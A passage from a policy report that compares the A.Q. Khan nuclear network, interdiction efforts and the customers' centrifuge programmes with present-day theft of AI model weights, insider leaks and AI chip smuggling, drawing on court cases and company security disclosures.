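The PSI grew out of a failed attempt to stop a missile shipment. In December 2002 the Spanish navy boarded the *So San*, a freighter carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen, but the United States let the missiles go because nothing in international law forbade the sale. President George W. Bush announced the initiative in Kraków in May 2003, and eleven countries published its Statement of Interdiction Principles in Paris on 4 September.

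Under the principles, participants agree to stop weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related goods moving to or from "states and non-state actors of proliferation concern". They promise to share information quickly and to strengthen their own laws where necessary. They also agree to search suspect ships in their ports and waters, and suspect ships flying their own flag anywhere. If another country asks to board a ship flying their flag, they should "seriously consider" agreeing. They can make suspect aircraft in their airspace land for inspection, or refuse them passage in advance. Participants must do all this within national and international law. The PSI has no treaty or secretariat of its own.

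The legal limits matter most at sea. On the high seas, normally only the country whose flag a ship flies has authority over it. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes exceptions for piracy, the slave trade and ships without a nationality, among others, but not for nuclear smuggling. Closer to shore, foreign ships have a right of "innocent passage" through a country's territorial waters, and it is debatable whether a ship carrying centrifuge parts keeps that right. A country has much wider powers over ships in its ports, so in practice the simplest way to search a ship is to get it into a friendly harbour. Resolution 1540 did not change these rules. Its paragraph 10 calls for cooperation against trafficking, but only "consistent with international law".

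The United States has tried to get consent to board ships in advance. Liberia, which registers many foreign-owned ships, signed a boarding agreement in February 2004, and Panama signed one that May. The United States eventually had eleven such agreements. Under the Liberian one, American officers who ask to board a suspect ship may go ahead if Liberia has not replied within two hours. These agreements help because much of the world's cargo sails under a few flags of convenience. But a government that is buying centrifuges has no reason to sign one, and can use ships under its own flag.

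By 2016 more than 100 countries were taking part in the Proliferation Security Initiative, according to Leonard Spector, a non-proliferation specialist writing in 1540 Compass. A country joins by endorsing the initiative's principles, which does not legally oblige it to act in any particular case. Malaysia did not join until 2014, and China, Pakistan and South Africa stayed out.

Participants in the initiative rarely describe what they have stopped. In May 2005 Condoleezza Rice, then secretary of state, said that the United States and ten partners had cooperated in eleven successful efforts over the previous nine months, but she gave few details. Secrecy is reasonable, since details could expose an informant or embarrass a government that had helped. But it is hard to judge the initiative by a count of successes without knowing what the cargoes were and how many others got through.

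### Does the BBC China belong to its record?

The best-known seizure that officials have credited to the PSI was of centrifuge parts aboard the BBC China in October 2003. The Arms Control Association has called crediting the PSI a misrepresentation.

The officials had some grounds for the claim. The United States, Britain, Germany and Italy had helped write the principles, which were then a month old, and the four countries did roughly what the principles recommend. However, they knew about the cargo from an intelligence operation against the network that had begun years before the PSI. The ship's owner sent it into port, so nobody had to board it at sea under a new agreement.

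Governments had intercepted shipments before the Proliferation Security Initiative existed. In April 2003, a month before Bush announced it in Kraków, German and French authorities arranged for a container ship carrying aluminium tubes bound for North Korea to unload them in Egypt.

The four governments would therefore probably have stopped the BBC China without the PSI. Meeting all summer may have helped officials respond a little faster, which could have mattered with the ship so close to Libya, but no public evidence shows that it did. The seizure is a fair example of the PSI's method, but not proof that the initiative made a difference.

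### Which of the network's deals would they have stopped?

Neither Resolution 1540 nor the Proliferation Security Initiative would have done much to prevent the original theft, because the Netherlands already had a rule that should have kept Khan away from the designs, and nobody applied it. Resolution 1540 would also have changed little about Pakistan's purchases in the 1970s, because Britain and the Netherlands already had export laws, but these did not cover the inverters and steel tubes Pakistan wanted. A country can comply with the resolution and still allow the export of a part that its laws do not list.

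The resolution fits Libya's order best. The order also offers a rough test of the resolution, because Tahir used one country that had the kind of law it demands and one that did not. South Africa controlled the piping that Tradefin built, while Malaysia did not control SCOPE's casings, yet both firms did the work. The South African law did not deter Meyer or lead anyone to discover him, but prosecutors used it to convict Wisser and Geiges. Two factories are a very small sample, but they suggest that such laws are more useful for punishing traders than for finding them.

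Controls in Dubai might have achieved more, since so much of the Libyan order passed through the city. An inspector there with the power to ask who the end user was could have seen more of the order than any licensing office in a supplier country. The United Arab Emirates passed an export control law in 2007, four years too late to affect the Libyan order. A proper rule on brokering might also have covered the Russian aluminium deal that Slebos allegedly attempted in 2004.

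The PSI could have helped against the shipments from Dubai to Libya, but only if someone had known which ship to stop. Even with sources inside the network, intelligence agencies let months of deliveries through. The shipments to Iran would have been harder to stop. Tahir told the Malaysian police that the used centrifuges crossed from Dubai on a merchant ship owned by an Iranian company. If the ship flew the Iranian flag, nobody could lawfully have boarded it on the high seas without Iran's consent, so the place to stop it was the dock in Dubai.

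The PSI would not have stopped designs sent as computer files, which can be transferred without a ship. Resolution 1540 applies to these files in principle, because the Council included technology among related materials. But customs officers have no physical shipment to inspect, and in 2016 only 73 states had export controls on nuclear-related technology.

Government buyers have also proved hard to stop. Spector noted in 2016 that no treaty forbids a state to smuggle goods in violation of other countries' export controls, and that the UN sanctions on Iran and North Korea never penalised them specifically for doing so. Iran's plant at Natanz had no working centrifuges in 2002 and about 10,000 by 2015, despite Resolution 1540 and the Proliferation Security Initiative. This does not prove that the two measures were useless, because Iran made many of the parts at home and might have built centrifuges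 faster if the measures had not existed. Spector wanted the Security Council to condemn state-run procurement and threaten to punish it. He had hoped it would do so in the 2016 review, but no longer expected it to by the time he wrote.

A sale that the seller's own government has approved would be the hardest to stop. If Pakistan's leaders did authorise the centrifuges for North Korea, Khan would not have been a non-state actor. Pakistan would arguably still have been in breach of paragraph 3, which requires controls against proliferation in general, but the officials in charge of those controls would have answered to the leaders who had approved the sale. Only the Security Council could have acted against Pakistan, and any permanent member could have vetoed that.

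The PSI formally covers transfers between states, but the centrifuge shipment to North Korea would have been hard to stop. Khan said the centrifuges left on a North Korean plane, and the direct route from Pakistan to North Korea runs over China. If Pakistan had instead sent them on one of its own military C-130s, no other country could have searched the aircraft without Pakistan's permission, even after it landed.

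## The customers compared: what designs, parts and skill each contributed

Export controls and interdiction are meant to keep drawings and parts from a buyer. How much this achieves depends partly on what the buyer could have done with them, and the network's customers differed enormously in that ability. Libya ordered far more than any other customer but never ran a complete cascade. North Korea seems to have bought about two dozen sample machines and some coaching, yet in 2010 it showed visitors a plant with 2,000 centrifuges.

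The table compares the three customers with Pakistan, which started from Khan's thefts, and with Iraq, which got its designs through the leak from MAN Technologie. The count of Iranian cascades comes from Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*. The figure for Iraq's staff covers the whole nuclear programme and comes from 1993 CIA testimony quoted by exportcontrols.info, a website on illicit nuclear trade. The site puts the number of key people at only a few hundred.

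| Country | What it received | Staff and industry | From first drawings to a working cascade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Khan's copies of URENCO designs, then parts from Western firms | An atomic energy commission, but little precision industry | About nine years to enough HEU for a weapon; earlier cascades kept breaking down | Nuclear weapons |
| Iran | P-1 and P-2 drawings, and parts for 500 machines, many of them poor | Three researchers on the P-1 until 1993; military workshops later | 19 years | 82 cascades in the main Natanz plant by May 2025, before the bombing |
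| North Korea | About two dozen P-1s and P-2s, training and probably drawings | Missile and reactor engineers; says it made every part itself | 12 to 17 years at most | A plant with 2,000 machines by 2010, and more since |
| Libya | Drawings, 22 complete machines and crates of parts, but no L-2 rotors beyond the two samples | Few specialists and very little industry | Never, after about 12 years | Gave up the programme in 2003 |
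| Iraq | URENCO blueprints and help from German experts | More than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians | Never; one machine ran after less than four years | War and inspections ended the programme in 1991 |

North Korea's dates are the least certain. Israel Defense's *Unraveling North Korea's Centrifuge Program* reports that Benazir Bhutto took CDs of centrifuge data to Pyongyang, on a visit that other accounts date to 1993. Khan's statement suggests a transfer took place between 1996 and 1998. The end date used here is that of the 2010 plant, though North Korea probably had a working cascade elsewhere before then.

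### What the drawings were worth

Iran and Libya both received drawings of the P-1 and the P-2, so the drawings cannot explain why Iran ended up with 82 cascades and Libya with none. Contact with people who had already worked on centrifuges fits the customers' results better. Pakistan had Khan, North Korean engineers spent years beside the workshops where his laboratory made its machines, and Iraq had German engineers to advise it. Iran took the longest of those that succeeded. It had drawings, bad parts and some meetings with the sellers, though part of its delay came from a lack of effort in the early years.

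Iraq at first tried to do without stolen designs. In 1987 it started with an old, unclassified American machine of the type Jesse Beams had developed, and by early 1988 it was having trouble making the parts and running test centrifuges, according to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*. It then turned to a German firm, H+H. One of the owners says the help began piecemeal, with no direct request for centrifuges. With German engineers involved, Iraq had a modified URENCO machine running by January 1991. It is hard to tell how much the stolen design helped, because Iraq changed its design and its advisers at about the same time. Iraq had also begun with the type of machine that the Manhattan Project gave up on, so we can't infer much from its failure about what the better public designs could have done.

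The stolen drawings may have slowed Pakistan down. Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, notes that URENCO had already abandoned the design Khan took. The plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they did not explain why the designers had chosen one material over another. Pakistan had been planning a simpler centrifuge, and switching to Khan's meant changing the rest of its enrichment plans too. Montgomery cites an estimate by the physicist R. Scott Kemp that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge design, while countries that developed simple machines on their own took two years on average.

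Pakistan might have had a finished design four years earlier if it had chosen a simple centrifuge instead of the P-1, but it would have had to build and run at least twice as many machines. URENCO's early models were of this simple kind and managed 1 SWU a year or less, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. At that rate, Pakistan would have needed at least 4,800 of them to make one bomb's worth of HEU a year, compared with about 2,400 P-1s. Khan's knowledge of European suppliers may have been worth more than the drawings, as the British MP Tam Dalyell suspected.

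### Skill that drawings do not carry

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. Montgomery's everyday examples are riding a bicycle and programming a computer. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons design. An article on their work in The Independent explains that some scientific procedures are so specific that even an experienced scientist needs personal instruction or long trial and error to repeat them. If weapon designers died without training successors, their skill would be lost, and nuclear weapons would to that extent be "uninvented". Somebody could reinvent them later, but it would be harder than people commonly suppose.

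Iran had all the materials it needed for its centrifuges, yet many of the machines went out of balance and, in the words of the head of its atomic energy organisation, "turned to powder". The engineers did not know why, and Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* recounts that they needed time and effort to trace the cause to their own technicians. Someone who had run a centrifuge workshop might have spotted it much sooner.

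But Iran did find the cause. Centrifuges are probably easier to learn about than bombs, because a bad one breaks at once and a laboratory can test another the next week, while few countries can test many nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about designers therefore applies only partly to centrifuges, where a lack of skill delayed the buyers by years but did not stop a country that kept trying.

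Montgomery (2005) argued in *Ringing in Proliferation* that because the customers lacked skill, the United States should concentrate on the hubs that supplied them. Their networks were shaped like a star, with Pakistan as a hub. He recommended a mixture of benefits, credible threats and clear red lines. This would have been good advice in the 1990s, but by the time he published it, Iran had its own workshops and no longer depended on the hub.

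Skilled individuals can also move. Johan Meyer, who built Libya's pipework, had learned about enrichment in South Africa's programme in the 1980s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States worried that weapons scientists would move in larger numbers, and it helped fund civilian research for them, partly through a centre set up in 1992. Agahi offers this as a model for dealing with expertise that remains after a programme ends. It might have worked on someone like Meyer, who wanted contracts, but it would not have worked on Khan, who had a laboratory and a national cause.

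### Why badly run programmes fail

Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, writes that a bomb requires institutions able to manage a large construction project, as well as materials and specialists. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, thinks that later programmes often lacked such institutions. By the count in Hymans (2013), *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, all the dedicated weapons projects that countries began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten begun since then have succeeded, and they took about 17 years. Hymans attributes much of the decline to poor management, especially under rulers who interfere with their scientists. Montgomery cites research that found that non-military personal dictatorships pursue the bomb more often than other regimes but succeed less often.

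Libya ordered 10,000 L-2 centrifuges before it had finished even a small test cascade of the simpler L-1, which suggests that the programme was badly managed. But bad management was not the only problem, because the network never delivered the rotors. Montgomery also notes that Qaddafi may have wanted the programme as much for a bargaining chip as for a weapon, in which case nobody had a strong reason to hurry.

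Pakistan fits Hymans's argument less well. Its uranium and plutonium programmes competed with each other, and hardly anyone supervised Khan, yet it got its bomb in about half the time Hymans gives for later projects. Khan's freedom, which made the exports possible, may also have spared his engineers the interference that Hymans criticises. The effect of management is also hard to separate from other changes after 1970. Export controls grew stricter, and the countries that started late were mostly poorer or more isolated than the early ones. Hymans's numbers would look much the same if export controls had caused much of the slowdown.

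### Kemp's argument

Kemp (2014), who advised the State Department on non-proliferation before moving to MIT, thinks that technology controls can no longer be the main barrier to proliferation. The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s and has stayed the same, while ordinary industry has improved. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, he argues that nearly any state could now make such a centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters can control.

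His historical evidence covers 21 centrifuge programmes. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the study included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that technology had once been a barrier but slowly ceased to be one in the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". In his review *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes that 13 of 20 states built enrichment facilities without outside help and that several others could have.

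In a later article in the Nonproliferation Review, Kemp followed the same technology through nine more cautious countries, some of which had very small teams. Australia's programme began with two people and had between three and six researchers in its first three years. Brazil's had ten to twenty, according to veterans whose recollections differ. In a passage quoted by Milan (2025) in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, Kemp estimates that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant to supply one bomb a year for perhaps $20 million, and that it would fit into a school cafeteria.

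In about 1960 Algie Wells, an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that 20 to 30 countries besides the leaders had the skills to develop centrifuges, as the National Security Archive's documents show. Kemp adds that a secret plant is very hard to detect. If many countries can build a centrifuge plant and are unlikely to be detected, denying them parts will not keep them from the bomb for long. He wants governments to address the reasons states want the bomb, such as threats from their neighbours and the status nuclear weapons confer.

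Kemp's argument is strongest on whether a country can make a centrifuge at all, and weaker on how soon that country could have a bomb. Khan said he had working prototypes within two years, but Pakistan needed about seven more to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon. Brazil's small team eventually grew to between 100 and 150 people, and its programme had cost about $250 million by 2005, more than twelve times Kemp's figure. The comparison is unfair to Kemp because Brazil went on to build better machines and a larger plant than one bomb a year requires, but it does suggest that the cost of a small start is only part of the total.

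The old estimates are mixed too. Union Carbide's 1964 study concluded that countries in Pakistan's class could not build a plant without help. Kemp could fairly answer that the engineering became easier after that. If so, projects should have become quicker after 1970, but Hymans finds that they became slower. Kemp's explanation is that running a research programme remains hard even when the engineering is easy, and he names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries limited by their institutions.

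### Why most of the customers bought

Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea all bought from outside suppliers, which suggests they could not have managed alone. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation in a US Department of Energy archive, argues that Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and North Korea relied on illicit purchases because they lacked the ability to make centrifuges.

A country's decision to buy is only indirect evidence that it needed the network's help. Montgomery thinks that the customers lacked confidence in their own industry and that the offer of a quick bomb tempted them. Libya is the clearest case, since it turned Khan down in 1984 because it lacked that confidence. Libya may have judged its own industry correctly, but other countries could have been too pessimistic about theirs. Iran eventually made its own machines, and it might have done so sooner if it had spent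 the 1990s on a simple design instead of arguing with the network about bad parts. This is speculative, because Iran put so little effort into the early work that progress on almost any design might have been delayed.

Controls also made the work slower and more expensive, as Kemp accepts. Jenkins stresses that Kemp does not want to abolish them. Controls can force a country to make parts at home and spend time finding its own mistakes. They also help to keep the best centrifuges out of reach, which matters because a country needs fewer of these and can hide them more easily. Suppliers probably delayed a machine considerably better than the P-1 when they cancelled an Iranian contractor's orders for tens of thousands of magnets.

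Albright, Stricker and Wood argue for stronger export controls, detection and interdiction in *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade* (2013). Houston Wood had written about centrifuges with Kemp only five years earlier, so both sides of the disagreement understand the technology. They differ mainly on how valuable delay is.

### Stopping, delaying and exposing a programme

Controls can stop a programme, delay it or expose it, and people who argue about whether they "work" often mean different outcomes. Controls alone stopped none of the five programmes. War stopped Iraq's, and Libya gave up its own after a mixture of exposure, pressure and promises, though the missing rotors must have made that easier.

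Delay is useful if something changes in the meantime. By 2003, Qaddafi wanted to end Libya's isolation more than he wanted centrifuges. Pakistan's quarrel with India continued, so delaying its program by a few years achieved little. Jenkins makes a broader case for time and politics. He counts only nine states as known or suspected to have worked secretly on nuclear weapons after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and says that all but Iraq and Syria chose or agreed to stop well short of a bomb. He must be leaving out North Korea, a large exception that joined the treaty in 1985 and tested a weapon in 2006, but his general point still holds.

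Buying from abroad also exposed the buyers. The network's customers used similar machines, so once intelligence agencies understood one programme, they knew what to look for in the others. Montgomery says this knowledge helped sabotage Iran's enrichment, including through the computer worm Stuxnet. North Korea drew attention to its programme by ordering aluminium tubes of a size that pointed to centrifuges. Samples of such tubes that it later gave the Americans carried traces of HEU. A country that followed Kemp's recipe and made nearly everything at home would leave fewer clues of this kind.

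If blocking purchases pushes a country into making its own parts, intelligence agencies lose orders they could have followed. But even Iran, which had its own workshops, still had to buy special steel and high-strength aluminium abroad. Few future buyers are likely to have another Khan to deal with. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2010) event summary, David Albright believes that such a wide network is difficult to organise and therefore rare.

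Montgomery makes the strongest claim, that the spread of Khan's centrifuges was a net success for non-proliferation because the designs slowed the buyers down and the trade exposed them. His earlier article, *Ringing In Proliferation*, found that Iran, North Korea and Libya had failed to cut their development times significantly, according to its abstract. He is persuasive about Libya, and he has a point about North Korea's first test, which used plutonium and so did not depend on Khan's centrifuges. But North Korea has expanded enrichment a great deal since then, and Iran had enough 60% enriched uranium for about ten weapons when the bombing began in 2025. Exposure came too late to prevent either, and in Pakistan's case Washington knew about Kahuta for years but gave other goals priority. The verdict also depends on what these countries would have done without Khan. He slowed them down if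 they would otherwise have built simple centrifuges in two years, but he helped them a great deal if they would otherwise have given up, as many countries did.

### Can AI or 3-D printing replace the skill?

If a lack of tacit knowledge held the customers back, a technology that supplied that knowledge could shorten the next programme. In his essay, Montgomery considers 3-D printing and artificial intelligence and expects the net effect of both to be small. A computer file for a printed part is easy to send, but printing the part well takes skill and expensive machinery, and exporters already control some of the metal powders. He found no evidence that printing had yet increased the risk from weapons of mass destruction. A plant of printed centrifuges would also give off as much heat as any other.

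He mostly discusses AI in terms of detection. Software might find suspicious sites or purchases, but in a 2021 trial it missed known risks in news articles. The trial is too old to be good evidence of what current systems can do for either side.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) reply that Montgomery's historical cases involved specialised hardware that a country had to learn from scratch, whereas AI is a general tool that firms and students everywhere already use. A state would therefore have skilled users before it had a weapons programme, much as Ukraine's drone racers became the core of its military drone force. Allison and Herzog think that language models could guide less experienced staff through work that once needed experts with long experience, and that commercial demand will keep improving the models' scientific ability whatever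 governments do about proliferation.

They put the contest into a simple model. At any time *t*, *P(t)* stands for a country's ability to hide a weapons programme and *D(t)* for the ability of others to detect it:

$$\text{RAI}(t) = P(t) - D(t)$$

The relative advantage index (RAI) is *P* minus *D*. *P* is initially set at 20 and *D* at 50, so the index starts at −30, which favours the detectors. *P* then rises along an S-shaped curve as AI improves. *D* rises in steps, because governments have usually strengthened detection only after a failure such as Iraq's hidden programme or the Khan network. If the index rises above zero, a country is more likely to succeed in secret.

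The model is rightly described as an aid to thinking and not a forecast, because its starting values are not measurements and its growth rates largely determine the outcome. In one scenario, AI progress levels off; in another, AI removes the main constraints. The observation about steps is the most useful part and does not need the model.

How much AI would have helped the network's customers depends on what each lacked. Iran's engineers spent a long time working out why their centrifuges were breaking, and a capable AI adviser might have saved them much of that time. They would still have needed decent parts and technicians with steady hands. Libya had no L-2 rotors and little industry to make them, so even an excellent adviser could have done little to help.

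## Comparing the network with the theft of AI model weights

AI models are worth stealing. A thief would want the model weights, the file of numbers a model learns in training, because anyone with that file and the necessary software and chips can run the model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) takes nuclear strategy as a precedent for AI and proposes a non-proliferation policy that would track AI chips and protect weights. Other writers think the nuclear parallel is misleading. The parallels with Khan's network below are this report's own, except where a named writer draws them.

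### Why a weights file is worth stealing

Training a leading model takes a lot of computing, data and research. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the trained weights avoids this cost and also escapes the developer's restrictions and monitoring.

The thief still needs chips and the model's architecture, the structure that the numbers fit into, but may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At that price, GPT-4's training bill would pay for about 12 trillion words of output. (RAND also gives the cost as roughly $0.0065 per word, which must be a slip for a thousand words.)

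States probably have the most to gain from stealing model weights. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece published in The Cipher Brief before the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, predicts that China will target models that American companies use internally but have not released. These could help with hacking, military work and the development of further models. In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that it has such a model, called Model 2, and no plans to release it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A criminal group could also use a stolen model without its safeguards, but would find it harder than a state to get enough chips to run many copies.

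RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and copies were circulating online within about a week. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Before the leaks, both companies had let the weights leave their own computers, much as URENCO's partners had let designs go to contractors. The harm from the LLaMA leak was limited, partly because Meta published a better model in July 2023.

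No spy is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a closed model from a leading developer. This is weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a spy has reason to keep the theft secret.

### Insiders and contractors

Khan worked for a contractor, had passed only a light security check and took classified reports home. The best-documented insider case in AI is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he began copying confidential files to a personal account in about May 2022 and had taken more than two thousand pages by April 2023. Around June 2022 he was discussing becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own company. He told potential investors that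 he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He resigned in December 2023, about 19 months after he began copying files.

The files Ding took described Google's chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, but did not include model weights. A rival would still need a chip factory, engineers and time to use the files, so they were more like Khan's centrifuge drawings than stolen weights would have been.

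A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors had pointed to his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, where he promised to help China catch up in computing power. But MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the judge found no sign that his colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that he meant to give it the secrets. His lawyer had told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg's *Google AI Espionage Trial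 Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

Ding was sentenced to one day short of a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The United States then sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

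Dutch investigators had a similar problem in 1979, when they could not conclusively prove that Khan had passed secret data to a foreign power. In both cases, it was easier to show that an employee had access to secrets than whom he meant to help. But Pakistan built a plant from Khan's designs, while there is no public evidence that anyone has used Ding's files.

AI developers also rely on contractors, on a much larger scale than URENCO did. Roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through platforms where contractors rate and test answers. Outside vendors vetted these people, and Anthropic conceded in its August 2026 risk report that many of the vendors' checks were inadequate. Anthropic also reported that a few contractors obtained a key to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. They had access for several weeks, until an outsider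 tipped off Anthropic in April 2026. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes, and nobody took any weights.

That same month, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for a contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web reported that Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond the vendor's systems. This may be the episode in the risk report.

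These contractors could use the models without being able to read the weights. FDO could not restrict access in this way, because an engineer working on a centrifuge part had to see the drawings. RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and having everyone else use interfaces that prevent copying. The files are also large, up to terabytes, so an unauthorised transfer is easier to notice than a few reports in a briefcase.

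### What developers say about their security

Anthropic (2026) describes similar need-to-know rules. Its plans from October 2024 include temporary access to weights, approval by more than one person, and research tools that do not touch the weights. These plans are part of a security standard called ASL-3, which Anthropic explained in May 2025 is meant partly to protect weights from theft. That month, however, the company amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state, and Khan was arguably both by the autumn of 1975.

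Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by thezvi, reports that security must now protect against insiders and that Anthropic recommends the whole industry guard against them, up to and including the chief executive. Khan's case supports including the chief executive, since he ran KRL and in effect vouched for himself.

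Other developers have made similar changes. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommends higher RAND security levels as models become more capable. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted which employees could know about sensitive projects and had moved some technology onto offline systems. These accounts come mostly from the companies themselves, and outsiders have few ways to check them.

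RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states, and that the necessary measures might take about five years. Attackers' tools have improved since then. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, finds that AI's hacking ability drove more of the report's changes than anything else and also affected its appendix on weight security.

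Methods are harder to guard than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the techniques behind a model are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The specialists consulted for the paper thought leaks through people were highly feasible for any kind of adversary, including weak ones. The paper's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information so that few people know all of it. At the highest levels of protection, this would involve restricting researchers' travel and communication, and it would probably slow their work. URENCO did not severely limit what contractors could see until the early 1990s, after a second leak. If an AI company waited as long, the models it meant to protect would already be obsolete.

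### Staff who report concerns

Frits Veerman reported Khan and later lost his job at FDO. The closest AI case is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024. In an interview that June, he said he had written a memo calling the company's protection of weights and key methods against foreign spies inadequate, and had shared it with some board members after a security incident. He said the company later told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his departure. As with Veerman, the two sides disagree about the reason, and it cannot be established from the public record.

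Formal protection has improved since then. Anthropic published an updated policy against retaliation in March 2026, with more channels for reporting breaches of its safety rules and a way for employees to make informal inquiries. Informal inquiries might have suited Veerman, who began by making anonymous telephone calls and vague remarks in a car.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights. It also protects their employees who report catastrophic risks, but only those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Veerman was a photographer at a contractor, so he probably would not have qualified.

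### Smuggling AI chips through third countries

A weights file can be sent across a border electronically, but the chips that train and run AI models have to be shipped, which takes carriers and traders like Tahir. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best chips, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Prosecutors in the United States and Singapore have since brought several cases that resemble the Khan network's trade. The table gives the prosecutors' accounts. The man in the Texas case pleaded guilty, while the other rows give allegations as they stood when the charges were announced.

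| Case | Goods | Route | Alleged or admitted cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, charges in February 2025 | Servers worth about $390 million | Singapore to Malaysia, final destination uncertain | False statements about who would use them |
| Texas, guilty plea in October 2025 | Nvidia chips worth at least $160 million, including attempted exports | United States to China, Hong Kong and elsewhere | False shipping papers |
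| Florida, charges in November 2025 | 400 Nvidia chips, with further shipments stopped | Malaysia and Thailand to China | A sham property company in Tampa |
| New York, charges in March 2026 | Servers, as part of sales worth about $2.5 billion | A company in Southeast Asia to China | Dummy servers for inspectors to look at |

Khan's buyers used similar methods. They used a chemical company and a fertiliser company as cover names, and they sent goods through Dubai because an exporter could truthfully name it as the destination. The New York indictment, if accurate, also weakens the case for end-user checks in places like Dubai, because a customer with enough money can stage what an inspector sees.

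Malaysia has tightened its export controls since its experience with the Khan network, perhaps because of it. In July 2025 it began requiring permits under its Strategic Trade Act for the export, transit and transshipment of advanced American AI chips.

The Khan network bought thousands of ordinary parts from hundreds of firms, most of which could honestly say they did not know what the parts were for. An advanced AI chip is a finished product from one of a few companies, and its purpose is obvious, which should make chips easier to control than centrifuge parts. But a smuggled chip works as soon as someone installs it, while Libya's centrifuge casings were useless without rotors.

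### Controls on chips and on weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued its first export control specifically on model weights, as part of a rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The control required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and some allied countries. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it was rescinding the whole framework, including the control on weights.

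The lost export control was probably not a major safeguard against theft. It applied to transfers that a company chose to make, and a spy would not apply for a licence, just as Johan Meyer did not apply for one for Libya's pipework. It would have been more useful for deciding where companies could keep copies of the weights and how well they had to protect them. The Cipher Brief argues for this part of the control and calls for the government to work with industry on security requirements for models stored or trained abroad.

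The chip controls remained, but in January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed them for China. It had previously refused licences for advanced AI chips by default. It now reviews applications case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, subject to conditions such as customer checks. The Texas defendant had admitted smuggling H200s and an older model, which Chinese customers might now be able to buy legally.

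Britain's nuclear export lists grew longer in the 1970s as officials learned what Pakistan was buying. The United States has both tightened and loosened its chip rules, partly because Nvidia has large commercial interests and partly because officials disagree about whether it is better for China to depend on American chips or to make its own. The Khan case offers some support for both sides. Pakistan learned to make parts it could no longer buy, but this took time, and some American officials had wanted that delay.

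### Distillation and independent development

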